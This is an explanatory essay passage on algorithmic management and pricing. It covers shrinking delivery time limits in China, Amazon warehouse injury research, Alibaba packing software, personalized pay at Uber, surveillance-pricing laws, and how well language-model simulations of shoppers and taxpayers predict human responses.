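A target based on past performance can keep tightening even if nobody's capacity changes. Suppose a three-kilometer food delivery takes between 25 and 45 minutes when the rider obeys traffic law, with every time in that range equally likely. The platform starts with a limit of 45 minutes and resets it each month to the longest delivery time in the previous month's records.

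Riders aim to arrive two minutes early in case they have to wait for an elevator. When a trip is going slowly, they ride against traffic or run red lights, which can save up to ten minutes.

| Month | Time limit | Riders aim for | Trips that need a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 minutes | 43 minutes | 10% |
| 2 | 43 minutes | 41 minutes | 20% |
| 3 | 41 minutes | 39 minutes | 30% |
| 4 | 39 minutes | 37 minutes | 40% |
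| 5 | 37 minutes | 35 minutes | 50% |
| 6 onward | 35 minutes | 33 minutes | 60% |

Every delivery is on time every month, so each new limit looks achievable from the records. The limit stops falling at 35 minutes only because riders on the slowest trips are already taking every shortcut they can. At that limit, a rider who obeyed the law would be late for half of the deliveries.

The software records the minutes that riders save but not the risks they take to save them. It therefore treats the time saved as spare capacity, and the risks never count against shortening the limit.

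If the platform had added two minutes to the longest recorded time from the start, the limit would have stayed at 45 minutes. Doing so in month 6 would raise the limit only to 37 minutes, because the recorded times now come from riders who take shortcuts.

Ranking workers against each other creates a similar pressure. If everyone in a warehouse picks 10% faster, there is still a slowest 5%. People who get hurt or can't keep up may leave, and their speeds then drop out of the comparison. The remaining workers' speeds show what pace most of them can reach, but not whether that pace is safe or whether the people who left could have managed it.

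### Shrinking delivery times in China

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published a six-month investigation of food delivery, which Chuang (2020) translated into English. Jin Zhuangzhuang, a former station manager for the delivery company Meituan, told the magazine that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometer delivery was 60 minutes in 2016, 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. A rider for Meituan's rival Ele.me said that one day in October 2019 the shortest limit he had seen for a two-kilometer delivery fell from 32 minutes to 30.

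Freelance riders lost half their fee if they were even a minute late. One rider in Shanghai said he rode against traffic on almost every order and saved about five minutes each time. Another estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver.

Caixin Global (2020) describes a vicious cycle in which riders raced to meet the time limits and self-optimizing software then shortened them. The limits did fall, but the software may not have cut them by itself. Meituan sent Jin three notices to speed up. Sun Ping, a researcher who had interviewed both riders and programmers, said the platforms made the rules and the programmers carried them out. Better planning may also explain some of the reduction, since Meituan's engineers had reported that an improved algorithm let four riders do the work of five. The companies refused to discuss their algorithms with *Renwu*.

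Riders could not avoid some delays by hurrying. One tower in Chongqing had 74 floors and a single elevator for deliveries, and riders waited 10 to 15 minutes in each direction. Meituan said its software allowed for elevators, but after one long wait at a Beijing hospital, a rider's next six orders were all late. The navigation sometimes gave riders walking directions, which could send scooters the wrong way up a road, and based the time limit on that route.

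Sun Ping considered shorter time limits the main reason for the growing number of accidents. Police in Chengdu counted 196 accidents involving delivery riders in 2018, with 155 casualties. But the industry was growing quickly, so such counts can't show whether each trip had become more dangerous unless the number of deliveries is also known.

Cities responded by punishing riders. In Shanghai's Pudong district, a rider lost 12 points for not wearing an identification vest, 6 for running a red light and 3 for riding against traffic. A rider who lost 36 points could no longer work. When *Renwu*'s reporters watched one avenue, over 70% of riders wore the vest while police were on duty, and far fewer did after dark. Some riders in vests still broke traffic laws. So the riders responded to penalties when complying was easy. Putting on a vest takes a few seconds, while waiting at every red light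 could make them late.

Some of the platforms' safety measures also took riders' time. Meituan's app made riders stop within five minutes of a random alert and photograph themselves in uniform, even in heavy rain. It interrupted some deliveries with safety videos. One rider who pulled over to watch a video was hit by a bicycle and sprained an ankle.

### How the platforms and regulators responded

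Within a day or so of the article, both companies promised changes. Ele.me let customers offer to wait an extra five or ten minutes, which critics said shifted the responsibility to customers. It also said it would stop punishing late deliveries by riders with good records, according to Sixth Tone. Meituan added an eight-minute buffer and promised to extend delivery times or stop taking orders in bad weather.

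Adding eight minutes to the 2018 limit of 38 minutes would bring it back to about the 2017 level. But if the platform keeps calculating limits from the times of riders who take shortcuts, the limit can gradually fall to 38 minutes again.

In 2021 Chinese authorities told the country's internet regulator to examine how technology companies use algorithms, as Seow and Zhang (2021) reported. The authorities also demanded that Meituan and Ele.me provide basic labor protections. That year a Meituan rider told AFP that he had delivered a meal exactly on time, but that a glitch recorded him as late and the app automatically fined him half his earnings, according to The Jakarta Post (2021). A time buffer doesn't help when the record is wrong. The rider needed someone who could check what had happened and cancel the fine.

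### Does a faster pace injure warehouse workers?

The Senate HELP Committee calculated from federal data that Amazon's warehouses had an injury rate 31% above the industry average in 2023. In each year from 2017 to 2023, their rate was nearly double that of other companies' warehouses. Amazon prefers to compare its large warehouses with others that have more than 1,000 employees, because its own warehouses in that group average 1,400. Neither comparison isolates the effect of pace, since warehouses also differ in their layout, the goods they handle and how carefully they record injuries.

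Amazon also points out that its rate of recordable injuries, which need more than basic first aid, fell 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries got faster. It attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers and cutting steps, not to pushing people harder. If that is right, the trend is weak evidence about whether working faster hurts people.

Amazon studied the question more directly in internal research. Its injury rate fell 40% below the 2019 level early in the Covid-19 pandemic, and a team called Project Soteria used data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks to investigate why. Amazon had stopped monitoring work rates in early March 2020 and paused warnings for slow work about two weeks later. It had also allowed unlimited unpaid time off until May.

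Soteria attributed part of the fall to the pause in warnings. It also estimated that 15 extra hours of flexible time off reduced a worker's chance of reporting an injury by 15%. The team recommended continuing the pause and testing more generous time off. Amazon's leaders rejected both recommendations and asked for ways to reduce injuries without hurting productivity.

The pandemic changed many things at once, so their effects are hard to separate. In 2022 Amazon had a second team, Core AI, examine data from Soteria. Core AI reached the opposite conclusion about speed. Workers who averaged 250 items an hour had little more than half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. Core AI suggested that some workers were "frail," meaning slower and more likely to get hurt.

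The two findings could have the same cause. A worker with a sore back may slow down, get a warning and report the injury a few weeks later. Soteria would then find that injuries were more common after warnings, as it did at some sites, and Core AI would find that slow workers got hurt more often. Core AI acknowledged that it could not follow individuals over time, so its figures might include people who had slowed down because of an injury. It also had no data on the speeds Amazon expected, and noted that a high target might make people rush and get hurt.

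Comparing fast and slow workers therefore can't show what would happen if Amazon lowered everyone's target, but an experiment could. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, machines bring shelves of goods to the pickers, so the pickers walk less but do intense, repetitive work in one place. *Human-Centric Order Picking*, a study with a large online retailer, describes how this setup makes people the bottleneck. Soteria suggested waiting 10 to 15 seconds before sending each new shelf. Core AI advised against a trial, and Amazon didn't run one.

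In 2021, Amazon tested moving pickers at a Washington State warehouse to a different job for at least a quarter of their shift. Injuries to muscles, joints and tendons fell by half in the initial results. The average picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. These results are encouraging, but they come from one pilot that lasted about three months.

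### A limit on picks

Another internal study, Project Elderwand, recommended that pickers handle no more than 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift to protect their backs. The average was 2,398. According to the Senate report, Elderwand estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of back injuries by 19.1%.

That estimate seems to assume that injury risk falls in proportion to picks, since cutting 2,398 picks to 1,940 is a reduction of the same 19.1%. But Elderwand also found that each extra 100 items raised injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, the limit would reduce the risk by only about 3% to 4%.

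The team proposed using software to make people take breaks when they worked too fast. Amazon says a pilot showed that this was ineffective. But an Amazon witness testified that the software had been unable to enforce the limit, so the pilot couldn't show whether picking fewer items would prevent injuries.

In 2024, after six weeks of testimony, a judge dismissed Washington State's citations against Amazon for unsafe working conditions. According to Amazon, the judge found that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, and an appeal upheld the decision. The state's failure to prove its case does not show that the pace is safe.

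### Laws on warehouse quotas

California passed a law on warehouse quotas in 2021, after Amazon workers said they skipped bathroom breaks or risked injury to keep up (Engadget, *Senate probe*). The law requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing, and bans quotas that keep workers from taking breaks or using the bathroom. New York passed its own law the following year. A federal bill introduced in 2024 would ban dangerous speed quotas and make companies disclose their quotas, according to Senator Markey's office (2024).

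In June 2024 California fined Amazon nearly $6 million over its quotas. The company said it has no "fixed quotas." When Senate staff toured a Maryland warehouse, they saw hourly rates for specific jobs written on a whiteboard, and a worker elsewhere gave them a photograph of another such whiteboard.

The dispute matters because a fixed target, such as 250 boxes an hour, is easier to disclose than a ranking. If an employer warns the slowest 5% of workers, nobody knows at the start of the week what speed will be enough, because that depends on how fast everyone else works. A law that covers only fixed numbers could encourage employers to switch to rankings. The fine shows that California was willing to enforce its law, but not whether the law has slowed the work or prevented injuries.

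### Packers who ignored the box

Alibaba, the Chinese retailer that owned Ele.me, used software to plan which box its warehouse packers should use and how they should arrange the items to minimize empty space. Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed them down.

*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons why packers departed from the software's instructions. Sometimes they had information that the software lacked and found a better solution. In other cases the instructions were too complicated, and packers couldn't or didn't want to follow them exactly. An order might include many items or awkwardly shaped ones, as Miller (2020) explains in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*.

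The researchers trained a model on past orders to predict when a packer was likely to switch to a larger box. For those orders, a new version of the software suggested a larger box from the start. They randomly assigned orders at Alibaba's warehouses to the old software or the new one. Among the orders the model flagged, packers switched to a larger box 29.5% of the time with the old software and 23.8% with the new one. Average packing time for these orders fell by 4.5%.

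Larger boxes cost more, but the time saved was worth more than the extra cardboard. Miller reports estimated savings of over $2.6 million a year. The published results cover packing time and box choices, but not whether the work became less tiring or packers shared in the savings. If Alibaba used the faster times to set a stricter pace, the packers could end up worse off.

The new software didn't have to identify why each packer had switched boxes, because a larger box helps whether the items don't fit or the packer can't work out how to make them fit. The toll problem is harder because a driver who dislikes the bus needs something different from a driver who has no bus.

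It also helped that the system could record both the box a packer was told to use and the larger one the packer chose instead. When a picker reaches for a high shelf without fetching a stool, the system records only a quick scan. If Alibaba had punished packers for switching boxes, they might have spent longer forcing items into the small ones, and the records would have made the instructions look successful.

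## Would a system that saw the constraints treat people better?

Most of the mistakes described so far come from software that can't distinguish people who are free to change their behavior from people who aren't. Better data could correct many of them. But if a company knew that the hospital cleaner couldn't change when she traveled, whether she ended up better off would depend on what the company wanted.

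### Charging more to people who can't leave

A company that wants as much profit as possible sets its price by the inverse elasticity rule:

$$\frac{P - C}{P} = \frac{1}{|\varepsilon|}$$

P is the price, C is the cost of serving one more customer and ε is the elasticity. The left side is the markup as a share of the price. If the company raises its price by 1%, it earns 1% more on every sale it keeps, but it loses |ε|% of its sales and the P − C it made on each. At the most profitable price, the gain equals the loss, which gives the formula. Finkelstein's revenue-maximizing toll follows the same rule.

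Suppose a ride costs $6 to provide. At an elasticity of −4, the markup is 25% of the price, so the ride sells for $8. At −2, the markup is 50%, so the ride sells for $12.

The elasticity in the formula is the customer's response to one company's price, so it depends on rivals as well as on the customer's circumstances. A shift worker who has to travel at 6:15 and can choose between two taxi firms can switch if one raises its price. Competition can therefore protect her even from a company that knows her schedule.

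### When ignorance protects people

Suppose a private bus company carries 150 people to the hospital early each morning, at a cost of $4 each. Thirty are shift workers who would pay up to $20 to avoid missing work. The other 120 could go later, and would pay between $8 and $10.

If the company can't tell the shift workers from everyone else, its best price is $8, which earns $600 a day. At $20, only the shift workers would travel, and it would earn $480. If it can tell them apart, it charges the shift workers $20 and everyone else $8, and earns $960. The extra $360 comes entirely from the shift workers, who each pay $12 more. The same people travel as before, so this is purely a transfer to the company.

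The shift workers owed their low fare to the other passengers, who could leave. With fewer of those passengers, the result changes:

| Passengers | Company can't tell them apart | Company can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| 30 shift workers, 120 others | Everyone pays $8 | Shift workers pay $20, others $8 |
| 60 shift workers, 90 others | Shift workers pay $20, others stay away | Shift workers pay $20, others $8 |

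In the second row, the company's knowledge doesn't raise the price for shift workers, because they were already paying $20. It also lets 90 more people travel. A single price protects the shift workers in this example only if the other passengers outnumber them by more than three to one.

### The same rule for pay

The wage formula from the ride-hailing example is the mirror image of this rule. When an hour's work is worth $30 to the company, the company pays $24 if drivers' elasticity is 4 and $20 if it is 2, so it gains by finding the drivers who respond least to pay.

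A platform could find these people without knowing anything about their lives. Suppose an app first offers drivers $15 for a certain kind of trip, then lowers a driver's next offer by 5% after each acceptance and raises it by 5% after each refusal. One driver accepts anything above $12. After five trips his or her offer drops below that, then stays close to $12. Another driver accepts anything above $8 because her rent is due. Her offer falls for 13 trips and settles near $8, so the app pays her less because of her rent even though it has no record of it.

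A driver who understood this rule could turn down a few $10 trips to push the offers back up, but a driver who needs the money by Friday is least able to do this. If all the drivers refused anything below $12, the offers would settle near $12 for everyone, but each driver would be tempted to accept an $11 trip. People who already overstate their availability to get shifts would have another reason to hide their constraints.

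### Different pay for similar work

The legal scholar Veena Dubal calls this kind of practice algorithmic wage discrimination. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), she describes it as price discrimination applied to workers rather than customers. Companies use detailed data to pay people different, constantly changing hourly amounts for broadly similar work. Her account draws on several years of research among app-based workers who were organizing.

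Dubal's definition also covers pay that varies with location, demand or bonus targets, even if the company hasn't estimated the least that a particular driver will accept. She objects to low pay, but also to the fact that drivers can't work out what an hour on the road will earn them, which she compares to gambling. She argues that this way of setting pay breaks with long-standing ideas of fair pay and with the spirit of equal-pay laws, and she proposes restrictions that workers could not sign away.

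On this view, estimating more accurately what someone will accept makes the injustice worse, and higher average pay would not remove it. But researchers would need pay records to find out how much pay varies and whether a platform uses a driver's own history to set it, because drivers' accounts of their work can't show either.

### Uber's pay in Britain

Uber used to pay British drivers by time and distance and keep a fixed 25% of each fare, so a higher fare always meant more pay for the driver. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and in the rest of the country by the summer. The fare and the driver's pay now vary separately, depending on the place, the time, the chance that someone will cancel and other factors that Uber has not disclosed.

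*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had used their legal right to a copy of their data, with help from the nonprofit Worker Info Exchange. Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Both figures are before costs such as fuel and insurance.

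Those averages count all the time drivers were available on the app. Uber counts only the time spent carrying a passenger or driving to collect one, and on that basis pay fell from £37.01 to £35.91, or 3%. Comparing the two sets of figures suggests that about four-fifths of the 14% fall came from longer waits. This weakens the link with personalized pay, because adding drivers to the app lengthens everyone's wait even if all drivers get the same rates. Drivers in the study complained about an influx of new drivers.

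The evidence on Uber's share of the fare is more closely tied to the new system. The median share rose from 25% to 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber tended to keep a larger share of expensive fares, and drivers earned less per minute on those trips. After paying the driver, but before its other costs, Uber had £11.70 left for each hour on a trip, up from £8.47.

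An Uber spokesman had already responded to press reports that the company's cut could reach 47%, saying that this was not the case when averaged over a week and that its share had been stable for many years. Binns and colleagues found some support for this, since the mean share stayed at 25%. Trips on which Uber lost money offset those on which it took a large cut, so the mean can differ from the median. A driver who got few of the loss-making trips would still do worse than before, and only 46% of drivers kept an average of 75% or more of the fare.

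### What the British records can't show

Of 114 drivers with records for the full year on each side of the change, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before. The split could mean that Uber tailored pay to individual drivers, but it could also have happened because the new formula favored certain areas or kinds of trip. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what Uber would have offered two drivers with different histories for the same trip at the same moment.

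Another of the study's tests gives a rough idea of how much pay could be tailored to individual drivers. The researchers trained models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 variables, such as distance and time of day. A model trained on trips from 2023 explained about 89% of the variation in pay in 2024. If the variables describe only the trip, most of the variation in pay does not depend on who is driving.

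The remaining 11% could still matter a lot. Long trips pay much more than short ones, so distance alone accounts for much of the variation. If pay per trip has a standard deviation of £8, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of about £2.70, which is a large difference for someone who earns £12 on a typical trip.

The same models are weaker evidence for the claim that dynamic pricing made drivers' old knowledge useless. A model trained on 2022 data failed completely on 2023 data, but one trained on 2017 data did fairly well. This suggests that something besides the pricing rule, perhaps how Uber recorded its data, also affected the comparison.

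Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver," using drivers' preferences and behavior. This shows that Uber intended to use personal data, but not that two drivers get different offers for the same trip, because the company could also follow this plan by sending airport runs to drivers who like them.

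The sample is another limitation. Britain has about 100,000 Uber drivers, and the 258 in the study had signed up with an organization that campaigns for them, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most. The researchers also say they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from changes in passenger demand, traffic or the number of drivers.

### Does pay depend on past decisions?

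Kala's *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* comes closer to measuring cause and effect. Uber began setting American drivers' pay by algorithm in 2022, and the change reached drivers at different times. This let Kala compare drivers already under the new system with those still under the old one.

Drivers' average earnings per trip fell, especially for drivers who rejected fewer offers, and pay became more unequal. Kala considers this consistent with an algorithm that uses a driver's past decisions to estimate the least they will accept and adjusts its offers to match, as in the example of the driver whose rent is due.

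The same pattern could arise even if the app didn't tailor offers to individual drivers. Suppose trips that used to pay $10 now pay either $6 or $14, with equal probability, and every driver gets the same offers. A driver who accepts everything still averages $10 a trip, while one who refuses the $6 trips averages $14. Drivers who reject little would fall behind just because pay now varies more between trips. Randomly varying the offers for similar trips wouldn't show which explanation is right unless the researcher also knew how the app normally treats drivers with different histories.

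In the British data, by contrast, drivers who kept or improved their hourly pay tended to accept a somewhat larger share of offers. The two findings are compatible because Kala measured earnings per trip and the British study measured earnings per hour. A driver who turns down poor trips earns more per trip but waits longer, and some British drivers suspected that the app also sent them less work after a refusal.

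This difference also affects how much drivers lost in the United States, where waits between trips became shorter. Suppose a driver earns $15 a trip and completes one every 30 minutes, including the wait. If pay per trip falls by 10% but the driver completes a trip every 27 minutes, hourly earnings stay at $30, but the driver drives more and buys more fuel.

### The case for personal pay and prices

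Kala also found that passengers paid lower fares after the change. The lower fares and shorter waits are the best evidence here that algorithmic pay can make a market work better, regardless of its effect on the people whose pay falls.

The earlier ride-hailing example illustrates the efficiency case. Raising everyone's pay from $20 to $22 an hour could add as few as 30 hours of driving, at a cost of about $89 per added hour. If the platform could offer the raise only for those 30 hours, each would cost $22, and the platform could afford to put more cars on the road on a wet evening or charge passengers less.

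The other drivers would lose the $2,000 raise they would have shared, so the case for personal offers depends partly on how many new hours or customers the offers bring in. In standard models of sellers who charge different groups different prices, the total gain to everyone can rise only if the company sells more. The bus company met this condition when it used its knowledge to bring in 90 new passengers, but not when it only charged 30 shift workers more.

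Charging some people less can also benefit them. A passenger who would pay up to $10 and gets an $8 fare is $2 better off than if she had stayed at home. She is also more likely than the person paying $20 to have a choice about when to travel.

*Decreasing Wages in Gig Economy* (2024), a game-theory study of ride-hailing platforms, is more pessimistic about drivers. It notes that many increasingly depend on platform pay for their living, and some depend on it entirely. It argues that the protective laws under discussion may not be enough to prevent exploitation. A platform that knew a driver depended on it would have little reason to pay that driver more.

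### When the same knowledge would lower the price

A system with a different goal could use the same information to charge constrained people less. Let *g* be how much a dollar in a customer's pocket counts compared with a dollar of revenue. The best price then satisfies

$$\frac{P - C}{P} = \frac{1 - g}{|\varepsilon|}$$

A company that cares only about profit has a *g* of zero, which gives the inverse elasticity rule. If *g* is 1, the price equals the cost. If *g* is above 1, the price is lower than the cost, so the customer gets a subsidy. For a road, the cost should include the harm each car does to other people.

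A transit agency that means well can still charge more to passengers who can't leave. Suppose it needs money to keep its buses running, so it values a dollar kept by an ordinary passenger at 80 cents of revenue. Its markup is 5% for passengers with an elasticity of −4 and 10% for those with an elasticity of −2. The agency charges the second group more because a higher fare drives fewer of them away.

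That changes if the less responsive passengers are poor enough. The agency would charge them a lower markup than the others once their *g* passed 0.9, which means counting their dollars 12.5% more heavily than an ordinary passenger's. If a dollar counts in inverse proportion to income, this happens when they earn about 11% less than an ordinary passenger. For someone who can't respond at all, the threshold is 20% less. The agency would want to raise her fare as far as it could if her income were above that threshold, and to cut it if her income were below.

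So the system needs data on income as well as constraints. A surgeon who has to be in the operating room at 7:00 is as constrained as the cleaner, but has a much weaker claim to a discount. Similarly, Durrmeyer and Martínez's personal tolls for Paris depended on the planner's goal.

### Laws on personal prices

In the United States, lawmakers have mostly treated the issue as a matter of consumer protection and call it surveillance pricing, which means using a shopper's personal data to decide what to charge. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, describes an investigation in which Target's app showed the same television at $499 or $599, depending on whether the shopper was inside the store or in its parking lot. Many companies accused of the practice deny using it.

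Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut have recently enacted restrictions, according to the Associated Press' *Consumer apprehension rises as US retailers adopt AI pricing tools* (2026). ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) reports that New Jersey's governor signed the state's law on July 23. The law applies to groceries and covers data that stores collect online and through sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026).

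New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June, the One Fair Price Act, and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul. The bill would ban prices that use data traceable to a person or device, such as income, browsing history or real-time location (Godoy, 2026, *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*). Companies could still offer loyalty discounts and lower prices for groups such as teachers and older people. In November the New York City Council passed its own ban, with fines of up to $1,000 for each transaction.

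Surveillance pricing bills in two other states did not become law. Colorado's governor vetoed one in June (Solomon, 2026, *Polis vetoes three progressive bills*). California's passed both houses but missed the deadline for a final vote at the end of August (Novak, 2026, *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*).

A ban like New York's would stop the bus company from using the cleaner's location history to charge her $20. The exception for group discounts might still let it offer hospital staff a cheaper ticket. But the company could get around the ban by charging everyone on the 6:15 bus more than passengers on the 9:00. If nearly all the early passengers are shift workers, the company could target them this way without using any personal data. The Godoy article describes only a duty to disclose when an algorithm automatically changes prices.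 Under that duty, the cleaner would learn why her fare was high, but the company would not have to lower it.

### Laws on personal pay

These consumer laws cover what people pay, so they do little for a driver whose app offers her less than it offers her neighbor. Some American rules address other parts of the problem. A Colorado law requires ride-hailing platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a trip. This makes it easier for drivers to refuse a bad offer, but it doesn't show them what another driver would have been offered. In September 2026 California's governor signed several bills on AI at work that, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), limit the use of AI in firing and monitoring people.

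The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further by giving people who work through apps a right to information about the automated systems that manage them. They can also contest decisions that affect their working conditions and ask for a human to review significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Separate rules help determine whether someone is really an employee. That status can matter more for pay, because employees usually have a right to the minimum wage.

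A directive normally has to become national law before a worker can use it against a private company. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four of the 27 member states missed the December 2, 2026 deadline. The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries listed with *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about half of the countries without a law were debating one just before the deadline, and that France was still drafting its version. It also reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

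The new rights should help most when the system has made a mistake. A rider like the one in China whose on-time delivery was marked late could ask a person to check the record. The rights would do less for a driver whose offers have settled near $8. She might learn that the app uses her past acceptances to set her pay, but the record of them would be correct, and a right to information and review doesn't require the platform to pay her the same as other drivers.

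## Do AI agents and simulated people predict human responses better?

Toll software and pay algorithms learn about people from records of what they did, so they have little information about how people would respond to a price nobody has paid or a bus that has never run. Language models might get around this in two ways. A company can have a model play the customer and see how it reacts to a new price. The company can also put an AI agent in charge of a shop, where employees can tell the agent when they can't work.

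### Simulated shoppers

To create a simulated shopper, a researcher tells a language model that it is a customer in a grocery store, names a product and its price, and asks whether it would buy. Repeating the question at different prices produces a demand curve.

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023, revised 2025), Gui and Toubia used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to simulate shoppers considering 40 common products. They tested 11 prices for each product, from zero to twice the regular price, and asked each question 50 times. They also surveyed about 1,000 Americans. The survey respondents became less willing to buy as the price rose, but the simulated shoppers became more willing at first and less willing only at higher prices.

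The model was filling in details that the question left out. When Gui and Toubia asked it what the simulated shopper had last paid for the product, its answer rose with the current price, as did its guess at the price of a competing product. Changing the current price can't change what a real shopper paid in the past, but the model makes up a simulated shopper's past and can make it up differently at each price.

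Suppose the prompt lists cola at $3 and the model fills in a price of $2.50 for the rival brand. When the prompt lists cola at $6, the model fills in $5 for the rival. The cola's price has doubled, but it is just as good a deal relative to the rival, so the simulated shopper seems insensitive to price.

That assumption is sensible for predicting who buys cola in stores where it costs $6, but wrong for predicting what happens when one store raises its price to $6. Gui and Toubia show that if the same prompt could mean either question, and the right answers differ, even a perfect model must get one of them wrong.

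Real people may make similar guesses about tolls. Drivers in Minneapolis seemed to take a high toll as a sign of a jam ahead, so a simulated driver who assumed heavier traffic at $4 than at $2 might predict their behavior better than one who didn't. The researcher has to know what people would infer from the price and make the simulated drivers infer the same.

### Giving the model more information

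Describing the shopper's age, income and so on made the demand curve more realistic but didn't fully fix it. Naming the rival's price made simulated shoppers buy Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more, whereas real shoppers often don't compare prices. In another test, adding personal details reduced the error at first but eventually increased it.

Telling the model that a survey had set the price at random, and asking it to predict the customer's answer, reduced the average error in the share of people who would buy from 53 percentage points to 40. Both errors are large, since someone who guessed 50% every time could never be off by more than 50 points. Training the model on the survey answers, with the same explanation, cut the error to 11 points. Gui and Toubia tested it on kinds of product that weren't in its training data, so it had learned something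 general about how people respond to prices.

An 11-point error can still ruin an estimate of elasticity. Suppose 50% of people would buy something at $5 and 40% at $5.50, which is an elasticity of −2. If the prediction is right at $5 but 11 points too high at $5.50, demand seems to rise with the price. If it is 11 points too high at both prices, the predicted drop is still 10 points. The average error therefore doesn't show how wrong the elasticity will be.

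Explaining the survey helped every OpenAI model that Gui and Toubia tested, up to GPT-4.1. Newer models are much stronger and may guess better, but they still have to guess whatever the prompt leaves out.

### How well do simulated people match real ones?

The most favorable evidence comes from Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. They used 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. They asked the model for an opinion in words rather than a rating, then converted it to a rating by comparing it with reference statements. The results reached 90% of the reliability that people achieve when they answer the same survey twice. Two of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive, which would benefit from cheaper surveys. The ratings measure how much people want a product, not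 how many would stop buying it if the price rose.

Simulations also seem better at predicting groups than individuals. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) gave models the profiles of 522 real people and asked what each would pay if they could name their own price. The models captured group tendencies reasonably well, but their accuracy for individuals was below 5%. That might be acceptable to a city that only wants to know how many cars will leave a road, but it would be a serious problem if the city wanted to know which drivers would be left paying.

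Even good predictions about groups can exaggerate how much people respond. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of attempts to validate simulations, GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 or higher with the real effects. But Gui and Toubia note that the predictions systematically overestimated the effects. If the toll software in the earlier example had overestimated by the same factor on every road, its predictions would have correlated perfectly with reality, but it would still have set the toll far too high.

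A simulation that gets the size of an effect wrong can still help rank options. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) found that simulated bidders ranked auction rules in the same order as human bidders. The main simulations cost under $400, compared with roughly $15,000 for a similar human study. The paper recommends such simulations for exploring ideas and says their low cost is not evidence that they can replace human experiments.

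Models can also fail to reproduce how people learn from one another. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models to simulate people in operations experiments. In one, human participants took the wait for a product as a clue to its quality, but customers simulated by a version of Meta's LLaMA model tended to ignore what earlier customers had done.

Some simulations are checked less rigorously against real behavior, or not at all. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) treats a model's own answers about diapers as the true demand curve. Demand plausibly falls as the price rises, but the simulated parents almost always choose Pampers when it costs less than the rival brand, much like the cola shoppers. *MALLES* (2026) gives its simulated buyers extra training to make them respond to prices, then compares them with real purchase records. Matching those records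 doesn't prove that a simulation has the effect of price right, because a store may have cut a price in response to demand that was already falling.

### Do simulated people have fixed shifts?

Shopping is an easy case because a shopper can usually decline to buy. If a prompt describes a commuter only as facing an $8 toll at 7:00, the model has to fill in the commuter's job, start time and bus service. Those details could change with the toll, just as the imaginary rival's price changed with the price of cola.

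A researcher can specify the constraints instead. Given that a cleaner must be on the ward at 7:00 and has no bus, a model will presumably predict that she keeps driving, but the researcher already knew that, and the city still needs to know how many drivers are like her.

Suppose a researcher simulates 1,000 drivers and gives 300 of them fixed shifts, when the true number is 600. Even if every simulated driver behaves exactly like a real driver with the same kind of schedule, a $5 toll removes 140 cars in the simulation and 80 in reality. The forecast is 75% too high because the simulation has too few drivers with fixed shifts.

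The cola test suggests that mentioning a constraint in a simulated person's profile could also exaggerate it. A simulated parent whose profile includes a school run might treat it as fixed, while a real parent could sometimes ask a neighbor for help. Language models may be more useful for suggesting constraints that a planner has overlooked than for estimating how many people have them.

### Simulated taxpayers

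Governments rarely get to experiment with income taxes, so researchers have also built artificial economies to test them. The best-known early example is the AI Economist, which researchers at Salesforce introduced in 2020. According to *TaxAgent* (2025), the simulated workers and the government that taxed them adapted to each other through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which software adjusts its behavior to earn a higher score.

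The workers' scores rewarded income and subtracted the effort of earning it, so they responded to taxes by design. A simpler model shows how much the designer decides. Suppose a worker's score is

$$(1-t)\,w\,h - \frac{\varphi\,h^{1+1/e}}{1+1/e}$$

Here t is the tax rate, w the hourly wage, h the hours worked and φ how much the worker dislikes effort. The first term is take-home pay and the second is the penalty for effort. The score is highest when h is proportional to take-home pay per hour raised to the power e, so the elasticity of hours is exactly e, which the designer picked. If e is 0.33, raising the tax from 20% to 35% cuts a 40-hour week to about 37.4 hours, but a cleaner contracted to work 40 hours would keep working 40.

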